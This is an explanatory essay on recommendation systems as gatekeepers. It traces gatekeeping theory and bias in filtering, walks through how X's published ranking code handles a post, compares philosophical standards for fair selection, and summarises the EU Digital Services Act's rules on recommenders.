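# Recommendation systems as information gatekeepers: design choices, bias and the standards for judging them

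## Gatekeeping, and how a feed is put together

A recommendation system, or recommender, is software that selects and orders items for a person, with or without a search query. Facebook, TikTok, YouTube, X and many news apps depend on one because their users and publishers post far more than anyone could read. Bekavac and Mayer report in *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) that when someone opens the main feed of X (formerly Twitter), the software gathers about 1,700 posts, then sorts and trims them. The software has excluded every other post on the platform before the person starts scrolling.

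Media scholars use the term gatekeeping for deciding which pieces of information pass through a channel to an audience, and in what form and order. Newspaper and broadcast editors used to do most of it. An informational barrier is anything in the system that keeps an item from a person who might want or need it, often without their knowing. Filters are meant to create some barriers, such as those that block spam, which hardly anyone wants. Other barriers do harm, and telling the two kinds apart requires a standard for judging them as well as a description of how the system works.

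### From the kitchen to the news desk to the feed

*Modelling Contemporary Gatekeeping* (Wallace, 2017) traces gatekeeping theory to the social psychologist Kurt Lewin, who in 1947 described how food reaches the family table. Food moves from a garden or grocery store along a "channel" made up of sections, such as finding it, buying it and carrying it home. The entrance to each section is a gate, and whoever decides what passes through it is a gatekeeper. Each decision is subject to forces for and against letting an item through. In a newsroom, for example, high news value helps a story through, while editorial limits hold it back.

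David Manning White applied the gatekeeping scheme to journalism in 1950 with a study of one wire editor, the person at a newspaper who chooses among the stories that arrive from the news agencies. For White, "news" was whatever the editor had selected. In 1972, Donohue, Tichenor and Olien broadened gatekeeping to include shaping, display, timing, withholding and repetition as well as selection. In 1991, Pamela Shoemaker defined it as the process that cuts billions of available messages down to the hundreds that reach a given person on a given day. Her definition fits a personalised feed better than a newspaper, which has the same pages for all its readers.

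After the web arrived, a number of scholars concluded that the gates had gone, because anyone could publish and audiences could pass stories to one another without asking an editor. Paul Levinson wrote in 1999 that the gates were disappearing, and in 2004 Williams and Delli Carpini judged gatekeeping theory redundant. Axel Bruns saw journalists in a smaller role, as "gatewatchers" who pick up and comment on what a community has already chosen, and he regarded Twitter as a neutral space for doing so. These views had some basis, since people in Egypt in 2011 and Turkey in 2013 used Twitter to get round state control of the news.

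The argument confused publishing with being read. When everybody can publish, attention becomes scarce, and somebody or something still has to decide which items appear on a given screen. In 2008, Karine Barzilai-Nahon proposed "networked gatekeeping". She called the people on the receiving side of the gate the "gated" and argued that they have power too. How much they have depends on their ties to the gatekeeper, whether they can produce information themselves, and whether they have somewhere else to go. Shoemaker and Tim Vos conceded in 2009 that "we are all gatekeepers", since anyone who shares a story selects for others. Aaron Shaw distinguished centralised gatekeeping, in which an authority decides, from decentralised gatekeeping, in which many small actions add up. On the discussion site Reddit, for example, a few hundred individual votes can put an article in front of everyone.

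Wallace tried to combine these pieces into one model. He distinguishes four types of gatekeeper (journalists, individual amateurs, strategic professionals and algorithms) and compares them by what information they can access, how they select from it and where they can publish the result. Stories move among them in no fixed order. For example, a newspaper may pick up a Facebook post, and readers may then share the newspaper's article on Twitter. The model includes algorithms, whereas earlier theory dealt almost exclusively with human gatekeepers. A drawback is that listing algorithms alongside journalists makes them look like independent parties, even though companies write them, tune them and can overrule them.

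### The people inside the filter

Four years before Wallace, Engin Bozdag, then at Delft University of Technology, argued in *Bias in algorithmic filtering and personalization* (2013) against the view that online services had replaced biased human editors with neutral computation. His central claim is that people shape the filtering both when they design the algorithm and while it runs. He supported it with a four-stage model of how information travels from its sources to the individual user.

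Selection starts before ranking, when a system collects its sources. Material that nobody has digitised is absent. Search engines also leave out some of the pages they find. Google said in 2008 that it knew of a trillion pages but did not index them all, because some duplicated others or because it considered them of little use to searchers. The software that collects pages can fail on a badly built website, and search engines may never index a site with a bad reputation.

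At the prioritisation stage, designers choose which factors count and how much. A popularity measure serves majority tastes and makes small sites hard to find. Twitter's list of trending topics instead favoured novelty, giving more weight to how fast mentions were growing than to how many there were. #OccupyWallStreet had already trended once in the United States, so it did not make the American list when it was trending around the world, while "IcantRespectYouIf" did. This could happen without anyone at Twitter having a view about the Occupy protests. Commercial interests can also influence prioritisation. A shopping-search company complained to the European Union that its traffic fell after Google began placing its own services above ordinary results.

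The next part of Bozdag's model is human operators, whose role contradicts search firms' claims that their core operations were fully automated. Google admitted to demoting websites by hand and to keeping whitelists that override its algorithms. It once removed the entire domain of the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* from its index for breaking company policy. Facebook took down a photograph of two men kissing. It also removed other pages as offensive and later restored them, in some cases blaming the reviewer. Operators follow written rules, much as journalists follow newsroom routines, but two people applying the same rule can reach different results.

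Personalisation is the last stage. It can be explicit, when people state their interests, or implicit, when the service infers them from clicks, searches and reading time. The legal scholar Eric Goldman had defended it as a remedy because if every user gets a different list, popularity weighs less and small sources stand a better chance. Bozdag accepts that relevance may improve but denies that the problem goes away. Implicit methods mostly record positive interest, because a click suggests that someone cared about an item, whereas the lack of a click may only mean that they never noticed it. Explicit methods depend on people knowing what interests them. Lavie and colleagues found in 2009 that some people who had declared no interest in politics were thinking only of local politics, and later showed an interest in international politics. Personalisation also affects the sender, since Facebook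 could hide all of one person's posts from a friend's feed without either of them knowing.

Readers often merge two well-known warnings about this stage. In *Republic.com* (2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein warned about explicit choice. He argued that citizens who can choose their own news will avoid facts and opinions they dislike and gather in groups that share their beliefs, which harms democratic deliberation because people need to encounter information that contradicts them. Eli Pariser, who coined the term "filter bubble" for his 2011 book, warned about implicit selection, in which a service removes what it predicts a person will not want without showing them what it removed. Even someone who has deliberately befriended political opponents may find their posts missing. Pariser also argued that people have an aspirational self that would like to be challenged and a present self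 that wants something easy, and that a system trained on clicks serves the present self. The two warnings call for different remedies, since giving readers control over their feeds might help those Pariser describes but would make it easier for those Sunstein describes to avoid opposing views. Whether feeds actually have these effects is an empirical question that neither book could settle.

### When a filter counts as biased

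Every filter favours some things over others, so bias has to mean more than favouring. Bozdag takes his definition from Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, who wrote in 1996 that a computer system is biased when it systematically and unfairly discriminates against certain individuals or groups in favour of others. Both conditions must hold. A fault that affects posts at random is not systematic, and hardly anyone would call a rule that always places fraud last unfair, though it is systematic. Anyone who calls a feed biased is therefore relying on some idea of what fair treatment would have been.

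Friedman and Nissenbaum sorted biases by where they come from. Pre-existing bias comes from society and enters a system through the attitudes of its designers or the institutions around them. Technical bias comes from the limits of the technology. Emergent bias appears only after release. Reddit offers a plausible example of emergent bias, because a story submitted outside peak hours rarely collects the early votes it needs, and this begins to matter a good deal only when users no longer share a time zone. Real cases can be hard to classify. In July 2026 X fixed a fault that, according to MediaPost's *X* (2026), may have filled feeds with posts from accounts that people did not follow. The fault was technical in origin, but whether it was a bias depends on who lost exposure and whether they had a fair claim to that exposure.

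The origin of a bias affects what designers can do about it. An engineer can repair a technical limit, but changing the code will not remove a prejudice in the design brief. To address emergent bias, designers have to think beyond the situation they had in mind. Where they cannot design for a wider one, Friedman and Nissenbaum ask them at least to state the limits within which people should use the system.

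### X's code releases

X is the best place to see these stages in working software, because it has published more of its recommendation code than any other large platform. It released the code in two separate collections, or repositories, at different times.

Twitter, now X, released the first repository on 31 March 2023. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, noted at the time that key parameters, feature sets and model weights were missing. The company updated the repository substantially in July 2023 and September 2025. The 2025 update added about 65,000 lines and brought Grok, the large language model made by X's sister company xAI, into moderation, post labelling and ranking.

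The other repository holds a rewritten system. X published it on 20 January 2026, ten days after the company's owner, Elon Musk, promised to release it with a new version every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). An update on 15 May added a small trained model that outsiders can run, a service that classifies the content of posts, and the module that places advertisements. On 13 August X added working values for the ranking weights and the code that filters posts, according to Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026). The August release also changed the mix of programming languages. In May the code was all Rust and Python; by mid-August, according to Pensler's *Auf GitHub*, nearly a third was Scala and Java, the main languages of the older repository, so X had probably carried over parts of its earlier systems. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM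 UPDATE*, a user's running commentary on the code, follows further changes through September, October and November, and then a release that affected 211 files.

"X's algorithm" can mean at least two different things, and findings about one do not carry over to the other. The 2025 code consists of dozens of services, and its ranking model uses quantities that engineers defined by hand, such as a reputation score computed from who follows whom. In the notes to the May 2026 version, X (2026) claims to have eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics" and to rely on a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, which learns from each user's history of likes, replies and shares. Bekavac and Mayer audited the 2025 code, partly because X's help pages still referred to it. In either version, published code is evidence of what a platform could be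 running, but it does not prove that the platform runs it.

### One post on its way to a reader

Bekavac and Mayer trace how the 2025 code handles a reply from someone who pays for X's blue checkmark when the viewer does not follow that person. The same example can also illustrate the 2026 code.

An eligibility rule decides whether an item may be recommended at all, whatever its score. These rules logically come first, but X applies them at several points, some after it has fetched the post. In the 2025 code, a reply must be less than 48 hours old, new to the viewer and not a duplicate of another candidate. The 2026 filters also drop posts by authors the viewer has blocked or muted, posts containing words the viewer has muted, and subscription posts the viewer has not paid for. Other rules protect the company. In its notes to the older repository, X lists the purposes of its visibility filters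 as legal compliance, product quality, user trust and the protection of revenue.

Candidate retrieval cuts millions of items to the hundreds or thousands that the system will score. Posts from followed accounts are simple to find. Our reply comes from a stranger, so some method has to connect it to this viewer. The 2025 code merges about 35 sources of such posts, several of which rest on a sorting of some 20 million accounts into about 145,000 communities of interest. The 2026 code uses a "two-tower" model. One neural network turns the viewer's history into a list of numbers *u*, another turns each post into a list *v* of the same length, and the similarity of the two is their dot product:

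*u* · *v* = *u*₁*v*₁ + *u*₂*v*₂ + … + *u*ₙ*v*ₙ

The posts with the highest values become candidates. The rest go no further, even if the more thorough model in the next stage might have scored them highly.

Ranking means scoring the candidates for one user and sorting them by score. Some pipelines do it twice to save computing. In the 2023 version, which Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, reconstructed for a simulation, a simple statistical model thinned out about 1,500 candidates before a large neural network scored the remainder. The main model does not estimate quality or truth. It estimates, for each post, the probability that this viewer will take each of a number of actions. In the 2025 code there are 15 such predictions, and the 2026 list runs from liking, replying and sharing to muting the author and reporting the post. The score is a weighted sum,

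*S* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*p*ₖ

where each *p* is a predicted probability and each *w* a weight that the company chooses, negative for actions such as blocking and reporting.

Re-ranking then changes the order. On X, much of this is done by multiplying the scores. The 2025 code multiplies by 0.75 for a post from outside the viewer's network and by 0.75 again for a reply, so our example keeps 0.5625 of its score, unless X has set other values in production. A base score of 8 would fall to 4.5, below an original post from a followed account that scored 5. The 2026 code also lowers the scores of posts by authors who appear repeatedly. This requires a separate step because the ranking model scores each candidate separately. A post's score therefore stays the same whatever else is in the batch, but the raw scores can't reflect that six of the top ten posts come from one person.

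After sorting, the system keeps the highest-ranked posts and checks them again. The 2025 code has four filters, off by default, that remove posts Grok has labelled as gore, adult content, spam or violence. The 2026 code applies its visibility filter at this stage and removes surplus branches of the same conversation. The system then inserts advertisements, suggestions of accounts to follow and other modules at fixed positions among the remaining posts. The 2025 code has about twenty such modules. The 2026 advertising module also tracks sensitive posts to avoid placing advertisements next to them.

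### Where a post can be lost

A reader who never gets a post normally has no means of knowing that it existed, and its author sees at most a low view count, which could have any of several causes. The informational barriers in a feed of this kind lie at these points:

- Collection. The item was never on the platform, or the system has already discarded it. X's 2026 store of recent posts deletes whatever is older than a set period.
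- Eligibility rules. A 48-hour limit suits gossip and sport. It also removes a three-day-old flood warning that is still in force, and no score can bring it back.
- Retrieval. Nothing in the person's history resembles the post. Someone who has just developed an interest, or a need, has left no record of it yet.
- Preliminary ranking. Where a cheap model thins out the candidates, its mistakes are final, since the better model scores only what is left.
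- Ranking. The post is useful but unlikely to draw a reaction. Newcomers can be short of evidence as well: the 2025 code fetches one of its measures of shared interest only for posts that already have nine likes.
- Re-ranking. A demotion lowers the post's place without removing it from the platform, and a place far enough down amounts to removal for anyone who stops scrolling early.
- Late filters. A wrong label, from a person or a language model, takes out a post that had passed every earlier step.
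- Mixing. Advertisements and other modules take up positions near the top and push the remaining posts further down.

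## Choosing the standard the selection should meet

People disagree about who has a fair claim to be seen in a feed, or to see what others have posted, but a designer cannot wait until they agree, because ranking software needs a rule. Every available rule benefits some people more than others.

### Newest first

A chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts with the newest at the top, gives more places to accounts that post more often, even though nobody has to judge the posts. Suppose a woman opens one after a day away and finds 200 new posts, 40 from a news agency and two each from 80 other accounts. She reads the top 20 and stops. If everyone posted at random times, about four of those 20 come from the agency, because it wrote a fifth of the posts. The chance that she misses both posts from any one of the other accounts, perhaps her sister's, is (180/200) × (179/199),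 or about 81%.

The agency could also increase its share to a third of the places (80 out of 240) by writing 80 posts instead of 40, even if no one had become more interested in it. Newest-first order therefore favours those who post often or just before their readers look, and both are easier for an organisation with staff and scheduling software than for a person with a job. Other simple rules also favour some accounts over others. A limit of one post per account gives someone who writes once a year as much room as the agency. A random order removes the advantage of good timing but still rewards volume.

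In *Communicative Justice and the Distribution of Attention*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2023) sees more merit in the chronological feed than many of its critics do. The feed is independent of content, so nobody at the company has judged one post better than another. This matters because people who decide what is good for others place themselves above them. Lazar still rejects the newest-first feed because readers have to do the filtering themselves and the company gives up its means of holding back harmful material or drawing many people's attention to the same thing. The company also continues to make value judgements elsewhere, such as which replies to allow and which rules to enforce. Even a feed that is neutral about content cannot be neutral about who gets seen, so a designer who picks newest-first is making a defensible value judgement that neutrality about content matters more.

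Lazar thinks theories of free speech give limited help here because they mainly address when a powerful body such as the state may intervene. Platforms intervene whatever they do. He compares them to an authority that has to choose the language a community will speak and can release an improved version at any time. Telling such an authority not to interfere would give it no guidance. The authority would be partly responsible if its language made misunderstandings easy or useful conversations hard. The comparison exaggerates a platform's power, since people can leave X and phone each other instead, but it describes the designer's position accurately.

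### Why a list of harms is not enough

A company still has to choose a standard for selection after it removes what is plainly bad, as Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) explain in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*. A rule against false news does not settle which true stories to show. Likewise, a company that stops ranking by engagement has to choose another measure, because the software works by maximising one.

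Stray and colleagues came from universities, civil society groups, Meta, Google, Spotify and the BBC. They merged four existing lists of values, including one from a large BBC study of users, and added items from other sources, among them African philosophical traditions that emphasise the bonds between people. Then about 40 members of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit body of companies, universities, media and civic organisations, each chose a type of recommender and rated how much every value mattered for it. Stray and colleagues rightly do not present the outcome as universal, since most of the people they consulted at that stage deal with the subject professionally.

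The list is most useful for showing where values conflict. Free expression can leave other users feeling threatened. A platform that inferred a user had a particular disease might get them help early, but it would have to intrude on their privacy. Entertainment may satisfy a person tonight when something more informative would have served them better over a year. The interests of users, content creators, the company and non-users affected by the service can also conflict. Stray and colleagues offer no formula for weighing these values and interests. The standards that follow are attempts to say which should carry the most weight.

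### Giving people what they want

The simplest standard is to serve the user's wishes. People know their own lives better than any company does, and respecting them partly means letting them decide what to read. But Pariser described a conflict between a person's present self and their aspirational self. Clicks record immediate wishes and mostly miss the ones a person would endorse after thinking about them.

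Lazar regards engagement ranking as a failed attempt to apply this standard. He adds that the platforms people use partly shape their preferences. If a feed has shown a man football for a year, his clicks on football are weak evidence of what he would have chosen from a wider range. One reply is that designers have relied on the wrong evidence and should ask people directly, as in some experimental rankings built on users' stated values. Lazar himself sees promise in agents based on large language models that would ask users what they want and why something disappointed them.

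Better questions would not remove every problem. Stray and colleagues raise the case of a person with an eating disorder who wants to see dieting videos. They ask whether the platform may, or even must, refuse the request if it can infer the disorder and research shows that such videos lead to bad outcomes for people who have it. The wish might be sincere and lasting, so appealing to the person's considered wishes does not settle the question.

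One person's wishes also affect everybody else, so a feed could satisfy each user individually and still produce a result that hardly any of them would have chosen. Lazar imagines a man in a tank and a thousand people who each have a button that adds one litre of water and earns them a reward. The man drowns if the water passes 700 litres. No single press kills him, but he dies if everyone presses for the reward. Online mockery of a stranger can work the same way, since each "like" is trivial but several thousand together are not.

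### Information as a matter of justice

A different approach starts from what people need. The political philosopher John Rawls called things "primary goods" if anyone has reason to want them whatever their other aims, such as basic liberties, opportunities and income. Van den Hoven and Rooksby (2009), in *Distributive Justice and the Value of Information*, add information to the list. In Bozdag's summary of their argument, people need to know their alternatives to plan their lives rationally, and information can add an option or show that one was never really available. On this view, a just society gives people affordable access to information media and teaches them to use information technology.

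Van den Hoven and Rooksby were writing about the digital divide, and they cite a United Nations study which found that people in rich countries were more than 22 times as likely to use the internet as people in poor ones. The woman with 200 posts already has access, but the selection determines whether she sees her sister's news. Hoffmann (2014), in *Google Books as Infrastructure of In/justice*, complained that Rawlsian writing on information had dealt almost exclusively with rights to access and with information as a primary good.

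Much of what is missing comes from Kurtulmus, in *The Epistemic Basic Structure*. The title refers to the institutions that produce knowledge, spread it and equip people to take it in, including universities, schools, news media and search engines. Kurtulmus faults van den Hoven and Rooksby for considering only how "informative objects" are distributed, when a person may have plenty of documents and still be unable to learn what she needs. The argument then runs as follows:

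- Rawls credits people with two moral powers, a capacity to form, revise and pursue an idea of the good life and a capacity for a sense of justice.
- Nobody can exercise either power well on false beliefs, so knowledge is a primary good. (Kurtulmus means by knowledge simply true belief.)
- Justice requires equal opportunity to acquire that knowledge, unless there are overriding reasons for inequality. It does not require that everyone end up knowing the same things, and someone who ignores an available report has suffered no injustice.
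- Only knowledge that serves the two powers counts. Curiosity about a singer's divorce creates no claim.

Kurtulmus doubts that anyone could set a minimum amount of knowledge that would be enough. In politics, people's influence depends partly on how much they know compared with others. Groups that researchers and the media neglect have a further disadvantage, since they must first inform the public about their situation, while better-covered groups can argue from what everyone already knows.

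Under this standard, a feed has a reason to show a voting deadline that it lacks for a joke, even if far more people would click on the joke. It is less clear what counts as an "opportunity", since a post ranked nine-hundredth will reach almost nobody. Kurtulmus sets social media aside as still in flux and does not say how prominent an item must be, so any threshold extends the theory.

Critics may suspect that these measures would lead to a ministry of truth. Kurtulmus answers that they are mostly incentives and public funding, that people remain free to ignore what they find, and that the state already shapes the media by enforcing property rights. Finland and Denmark, which have press subsidies and independent public broadcasters, have more informative and diverse media than the United States and have not given up basic liberties to get them. This is a good answer about how to fund journalism,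 but it is less reassuring about a ranked feed, where a person or a classifier would have to decide, item by item, which knowledge people need.

### What a democracy needs from its news

People who agree that citizens need political information still disagree about how much they need and what they need it for. Helberger (2019), in *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders*, traces this disagreement to rival ideas of democracy. She develops three kinds of recommender from these ideas (liberal, participatory and deliberative) and sketches a fourth, critical kind more briefly.

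| Model | Values to optimise for | What the recommender would favour | Nudging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Autonomy, self-development, dispersed power | Whatever the user prefers, plus the main political issues at election time | None; users can change the settings |
| Participatory | Inclusion, active citizenship | The main viewpoints in proportion to their place in society, with background and a tone that mobilises | Towards political news |
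| Deliberative | Tolerance, open-mindedness, public debate | Differing views on an equal footing, in a calm and rational tone | Towards views the reader has not met |
| Critical | Inclusion of marginalised voices, resistance to prejudice | Minority and unpopular voices, including provocative ones | Active |

On the liberal view, a citizen's main political task is to vote. Journalists should warn the public in a crisis and explain the choices before an election, but for the rest of the year people may watch cat videos if they choose. A recommender may rank popular opinions highest, provided nobody intentionally excludes the others. Participatory democrats object that self-government needs citizens to take part between elections too, and that the common interest comes before private taste. Deliberative democrats hold that people form their opinions by meeting opposing arguments, rather than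 starting with fixed ones. On this view personalisation is useful, because software can use data on a reader's views to find objections she has never heard.

The same feed can succeed under one of these models and fail under another. A deliberative democrat would see a narrow range of news as a serious failing. A liberal might welcome it as an "expertise bubble" in which a well-informed person becomes better informed, and a participatory or critical democrat might value an enclosed space where members of a marginalised group gain the confidence to speak out. Helberger concludes that there is no gold standard. A designer could object that this lists the options without helping to choose between them, but outsiders can still hold a service to the model it claims to follow. Helberger also thinks that some services suit some models better. A public broadcaster could run a deliberative recommender,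 for example, which she considers unlikely on social media.

According to *Algorithmic News Diversity and Democratic Theory*, work on news recommenders has drawn mostly on liberal and deliberative theory and has often ignored agonism, the view that political conflict is permanent and should be out in the open. A feed tuned for calm and consensus would show less of the conflict that agonists think citizens should see.

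Giving opposing views equal room causes a different problem when the dispute is about facts. Kurtulmus cites British coverage of the supposed link between the MMR vaccine and autism, and American coverage of climate change. In both cases, journalists gave the scientific consensus and its challengers roughly equal space, which misled the public about the facts and about how many scientists stood on each side. The deliberative model is safer as a guide to disputes over values, and a designer who adopts it needs a way to tell the two kinds of dispute apart. Vrijenhoek, Kaya and colleagues (2020) propose metrics for such standards in *Recommenders with a mission*.

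### Fair shares of attention

Speakers and publishers want something from a feed too, not only readers. *Amplified Speech*, an article in the *Cardozo Law Review*, describes the history of free speech as largely a struggle over the means of reaching an audience, from printing presses, megaphones and radio waves to algorithms.

In his theory of communicative justice, Lazar tries to be fair to both sides. He starts with the interests that communication serves. Some are valuable in themselves, such as being acknowledged and talking with others as equals. Others are instrumental, including knowledge, coordination, a sense of identity and entertainment. He calls one collective interest civic robustness, which is the ability of people subject to some power to find one another and hold it to account. This requires some shared attention, since people have to know that others are looking at the same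 thing. Because attention is scarce, how it is distributed among moral equals is a question of justice.

Lazar applies Rawls's rule for jobs and offices, fair equality of opportunity, to speakers. Talent and effort may affect who gets an audience, but irrelevant traits such as race may not. He argues that most platforms fall short because they are built to give more attention to those who already have a lot of it. For audiences, his priority is that members of disadvantaged groups are not served worse because of their position in society. Neither principle automatically overrides the other, so a designer should consider giving speakers a less equal chance if audiences would gain a great deal from it.

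The political theorists Joshua Cohen and Archon Fung defend a fair opportunity to speak but hold that it "is not a right to have others listen". The law professor James Grimmelmann gives listeners an even stronger position. In *Listeners' Choices*, Grimmelmann (2019) describes speech as a matching problem and holds that American free-speech doctrine consistently honours the choices of listeners. That claim is about law, but it suggests the moral objection that nobody is entitled to the attention of a person who would rather hear someone else. Lazar grants that a platform cannot make anyone listen, and asks only for a real opportunity to reach an audience. Listeners also cannot reject what they have never seen, so a newcomer filtered out at the retrieval stage has not lost a fair contest. But giving every newcomer a fair trial would take places from other people, who have claims as well.

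A more basic objection to Lazar's list of interests is that a company acting on it would be imposing one philosopher's view of good communication. He tries to reduce this problem by choosing interests that people share whatever their politics, but concedes that full neutrality is impossible. Somebody still has to decide, for example, what counts as manipulation. He would resolve the remaining problem through democratic authorisation, which means that a lot depends on who does the authorising.

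### The company's own voice

Platforms have their own answer to that question. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 United States Supreme Court case that *First Amendment Governance* discusses, they claimed that state laws dictating how they moderate content violated their freedom of expression. Whether or not the Constitution supports it, the claim has moral appeal. A newspaper may take sides, and a knitting forum may leave out politics. If every service had to apply the same public-spirited standard, readers would have fewer kinds of service to choose from, and governments could use that standard to influence all of them.

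Lazar partly agrees. He thinks people have a weaker claim to help in reaching an audience than to freedom from being silenced, so platforms may enforce well-founded rules about what they carry. He also accepts that private companies can be a useful obstacle to an overbearing state. But he argues that a company that shapes how millions of other people deal with one another is governing them, and can't treat the principles on which it governs as mere self-expression. This seems right for X or Facebook and wrong for the knitting forum, though there is no sharp line between them. In any case, editorial freedom concerns who may choose, and even an editor whom nobody can overrule needs a reason for putting one story above another.

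### Who is steering already

Any standard that goes beyond users' own wishes is open to the charge of paternalism, because somebody else decides what is good for adults who did not ask. Helberger takes this objection seriously. She quotes the media scholar Jesper Strömbäck's view that how people spend their time and mental energy is up to them, and she accepts that there is a fine line between educating readers and manipulating them.

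Defenders of such standards reply that engagement ranking steers people too. Persuasion's *Attention Is Power*, an opinion piece, blames advertising for feeds that maximise engagement instead of serving users. The defenders are right that ranking steers people, since a company that gives a predicted reply more weight than a predicted like has decided what to promote without leaving that decision to users. But this shows only that steering is unavoidable, not that all steering is equally acceptable or that a well-meaning overseer is always better than a greedy one. Strictly speaking, paternalism means overriding people's wishes for their own good. Engagement ranking serves the company's good, so the proper complaint against it is exploitation.

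Whether a designer's interference is justified depends partly on whom it is meant to benefit. Hiding dieting videos from someone who has asked for them is fully paternalistic, and only the seriousness of the illness could justify it. Showing a voter an election story is less paternalistic, because her neighbours will also have to live under the council she helps to elect. The burden on the person matters too. She can easily scroll past an unwanted story in third place, but withholding the football results until she has read it would be coercive.

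Someone who can put any story near the top of a ranking holds considerable power, even if readers remain free to scroll past it. Kurtulmus cites experiments by Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson in which altered search rankings changed the voting preferences of undecided voters.

### A good selection and the right to make it

Lazar imagines an advanced AI system that governs all public communication. It serves people's interests in communicating, distributes the benefits fairly and protects everyone's rights. Even then, we would need an account of what gives it the right to rule. He therefore separates three questions about any such power: what ends it serves, who holds it, and how they use it. The standards discussed so far mostly concern the ends.

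Whether a selection is good is a separate question from whether the people who made it had the right to do so. An owner might secretly order engineers to boost excellent journalism, which would improve the feed even though nobody had given him the authority. An assembly of users with a proper mandate might also make a bad selection by voting for a feed full of rumours.

Lazar thinks that users' consent to the terms when they join is too weak a source of authority. Once everyone is on a network, refusing means exclusion from it, and misinformation also harms people who never joined. Elected governments have a stronger claim to authority, but they are among the powers that citizens most need to criticise, and one country's rules can end up governing users in another. He therefore proposes that governments set a broad mandate and stay well away from daily decisions, which private platforms with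 different incentives or independent public bodies modelled on the BBC would make. Until then, companies that honestly pursue the right ends may have temporary authority, because they are competent and no better candidate exists. The weakness of this concession is that the companies would both benefit from the arrangement and run it, so it could last a long time.

Lazar wants platforms to use their power under public rules set in advance, apply those rules consistently, and be audited afterwards. Ranking affects everyone at once, so he cares more about checks on the whole system's effects than about appeals over single posts. He is unimpressed by Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, because Meta sets its remit and controls what happens to its rulings.

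### A local election story that few users click

Suppose a small local newspaper posts a comparison of the town council candidates ten days before the vote. The platform tests the post on some users in the town. One in a hundred of them clicks on it, compared with six in a hundred for an average post.

A designer who serves people's immediate wishes ranks the story low. One who serves their considered wishes asks whether they want local politics in their feed and shows the story only to those who say yes. In a chronological feed, the paper's followers see the story if they look soon after it is posted, and the paper can make that more likely by reposting it every hour.

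If information is a primary good, the low click rate matters much less. Every voter in the town needs a real opportunity to learn what the candidates propose, so the designer puts the story where every voter will notice it at least once before polling day. Voters who notice it and scroll past have still had that opportunity. But if the article is behind a paywall, a high place in the feed is not enough.

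Helberger's liberal designer would normally recommend what readers click on but makes an exception at election time, perhaps by putting the story on a general page that everyone sees and leaving the personalised list unchanged. A participatory designer shows it to all groups in the town, adds background and prefers a version lively enough to get people to vote. A deliberative designer sets the candidates' arguments side by side and directs each reader to the one she has not yet considered. A critical designer would look for people missing from the comparison, such as tenants on an estate that floods, and might put their post above the newspaper's.

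Following Lazar, a designer would want much of the town to see the story at about the same time and to know that others had seen it, so that people could discuss it and press the candidates. She would also check whether the low click rate hides a difference between richer and poorer districts. Fairness to publishers instead entitles the newspaper to a trial on the same terms as a national outlet. If the townspeople have had a proper chance to see the story and lost interest, the newspaper has no further claim. The voters still have a claim to the information, but another publisher's article might satisfy it. Editorial freedom permits the company to do any of these things but doesn't help it choose among them.

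Whoever raises the story is also deciding, days before a vote, which newspapers count as local news and which candidates deserve a mention. The company would largely meet Lazar's procedural demands if it published a rule for such choices before anyone declared their candidacy, applied it in every town and opened it to auditors afterwards. It would not meet them by having an employee pick the same article that afternoon, even if the article ended up in the same place.

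## What the law requires of ranked feeds

The law may limit how a company can apply the standard its designers have chosen. None of the large jurisdictions prescribes a ranking formula. The European Union requires big platforms to explain their recommenders, offer an alternative and address the harm that ranking may do. In the United States, the Constitution protects at least some ranking as the company's own speech. China instructs companies on what to put on the first screen. ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, has had to deal with all three legal systems because it runs a separate app, Douyin, for users in China.

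### What counts as a recommender, and what the company must explain

The EU regulates ranked feeds mainly through the Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024. Article 3(s) defines a recommender system as a fully or partly automated system that a platform uses to suggest specific information to users or to prioritise it, whether or not the user has searched for something. The definition also covers anything else that determines the "relative order or prominence" of what appears. It does not require machine learning or personal data, so newest-first feeds, trending lists and sorted comments all count. On X, the definition probably covers retrieval and filtering as well as the ranking model, since a post that retrieval misses gets no prominence.

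Article 27 requires every online platform except the smallest to explain the "main parameters" of its recommender in plain language in its terms and conditions. The company must name the most significant criteria, give the reasons for their relative importance and say how users can change them. It does not have to publish numerical weights, though X released working values in August 2026. Publishing code does not replace the explanation, because few users can read it. A vague explanation could comply with the article while telling users very little about why a relative's post is missing from their feed.

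Article 17 separately requires platforms to give an author a specific statement of reasons when they demote a post because it is illegal or breaks their terms. In July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court ruled against X for restricting the visibility of the account of Danny Mekić, a Dutch doctoral researcher, without properly telling him why.

The duty to give reasons under Article 17 does not cover posts that simply score badly. Suppose two posts would each score 10. A classifier decides that the first breaks a rule on borderline content, and the system multiplies its score by 0.1. The second drops to 1 because the model predicts that nobody will reply. Both posts now score 1, but only the first author can demand reasons. The distinction makes sense for punishment, since a low prediction does not imply that the author did anything wrong. It is less satisfactory for an author who wants to be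 read. A company could also avoid giving explanations by training its model to predict low engagement for material that it would otherwise have demoted openly.

The DSA places further duties on "very large" platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these extra duties itself and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Its register, updated on 6 November 2026, lists X with 115.1 million users, TikTok with 135.9 million, and Facebook and Instagram with 259 million each. The Commission added Reddit on 31 August 2026, and the duties begin four months after a company receives notice of its designation.

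### The right to a feed without profiling

Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer, for each recommender, at least one option that is not based on profiling. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their interests or behaviour. X's ranking scores result from profiling because they are based on predictions from each viewer's history. A compliant alternative must sort by something that does not involve such an evaluation, for example a post's age or its total number of shares.

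Most platforms offer a chronological feed, but the law does not require one. A list of the country's most-shared posts would also meet Article 38's requirement because it avoids profiling, even though it would rank posts entirely by engagement. Article 38 therefore helps people who object to a company drawing conclusions about them, but it does not guarantee an alternative for people who object to ranking by popularity.

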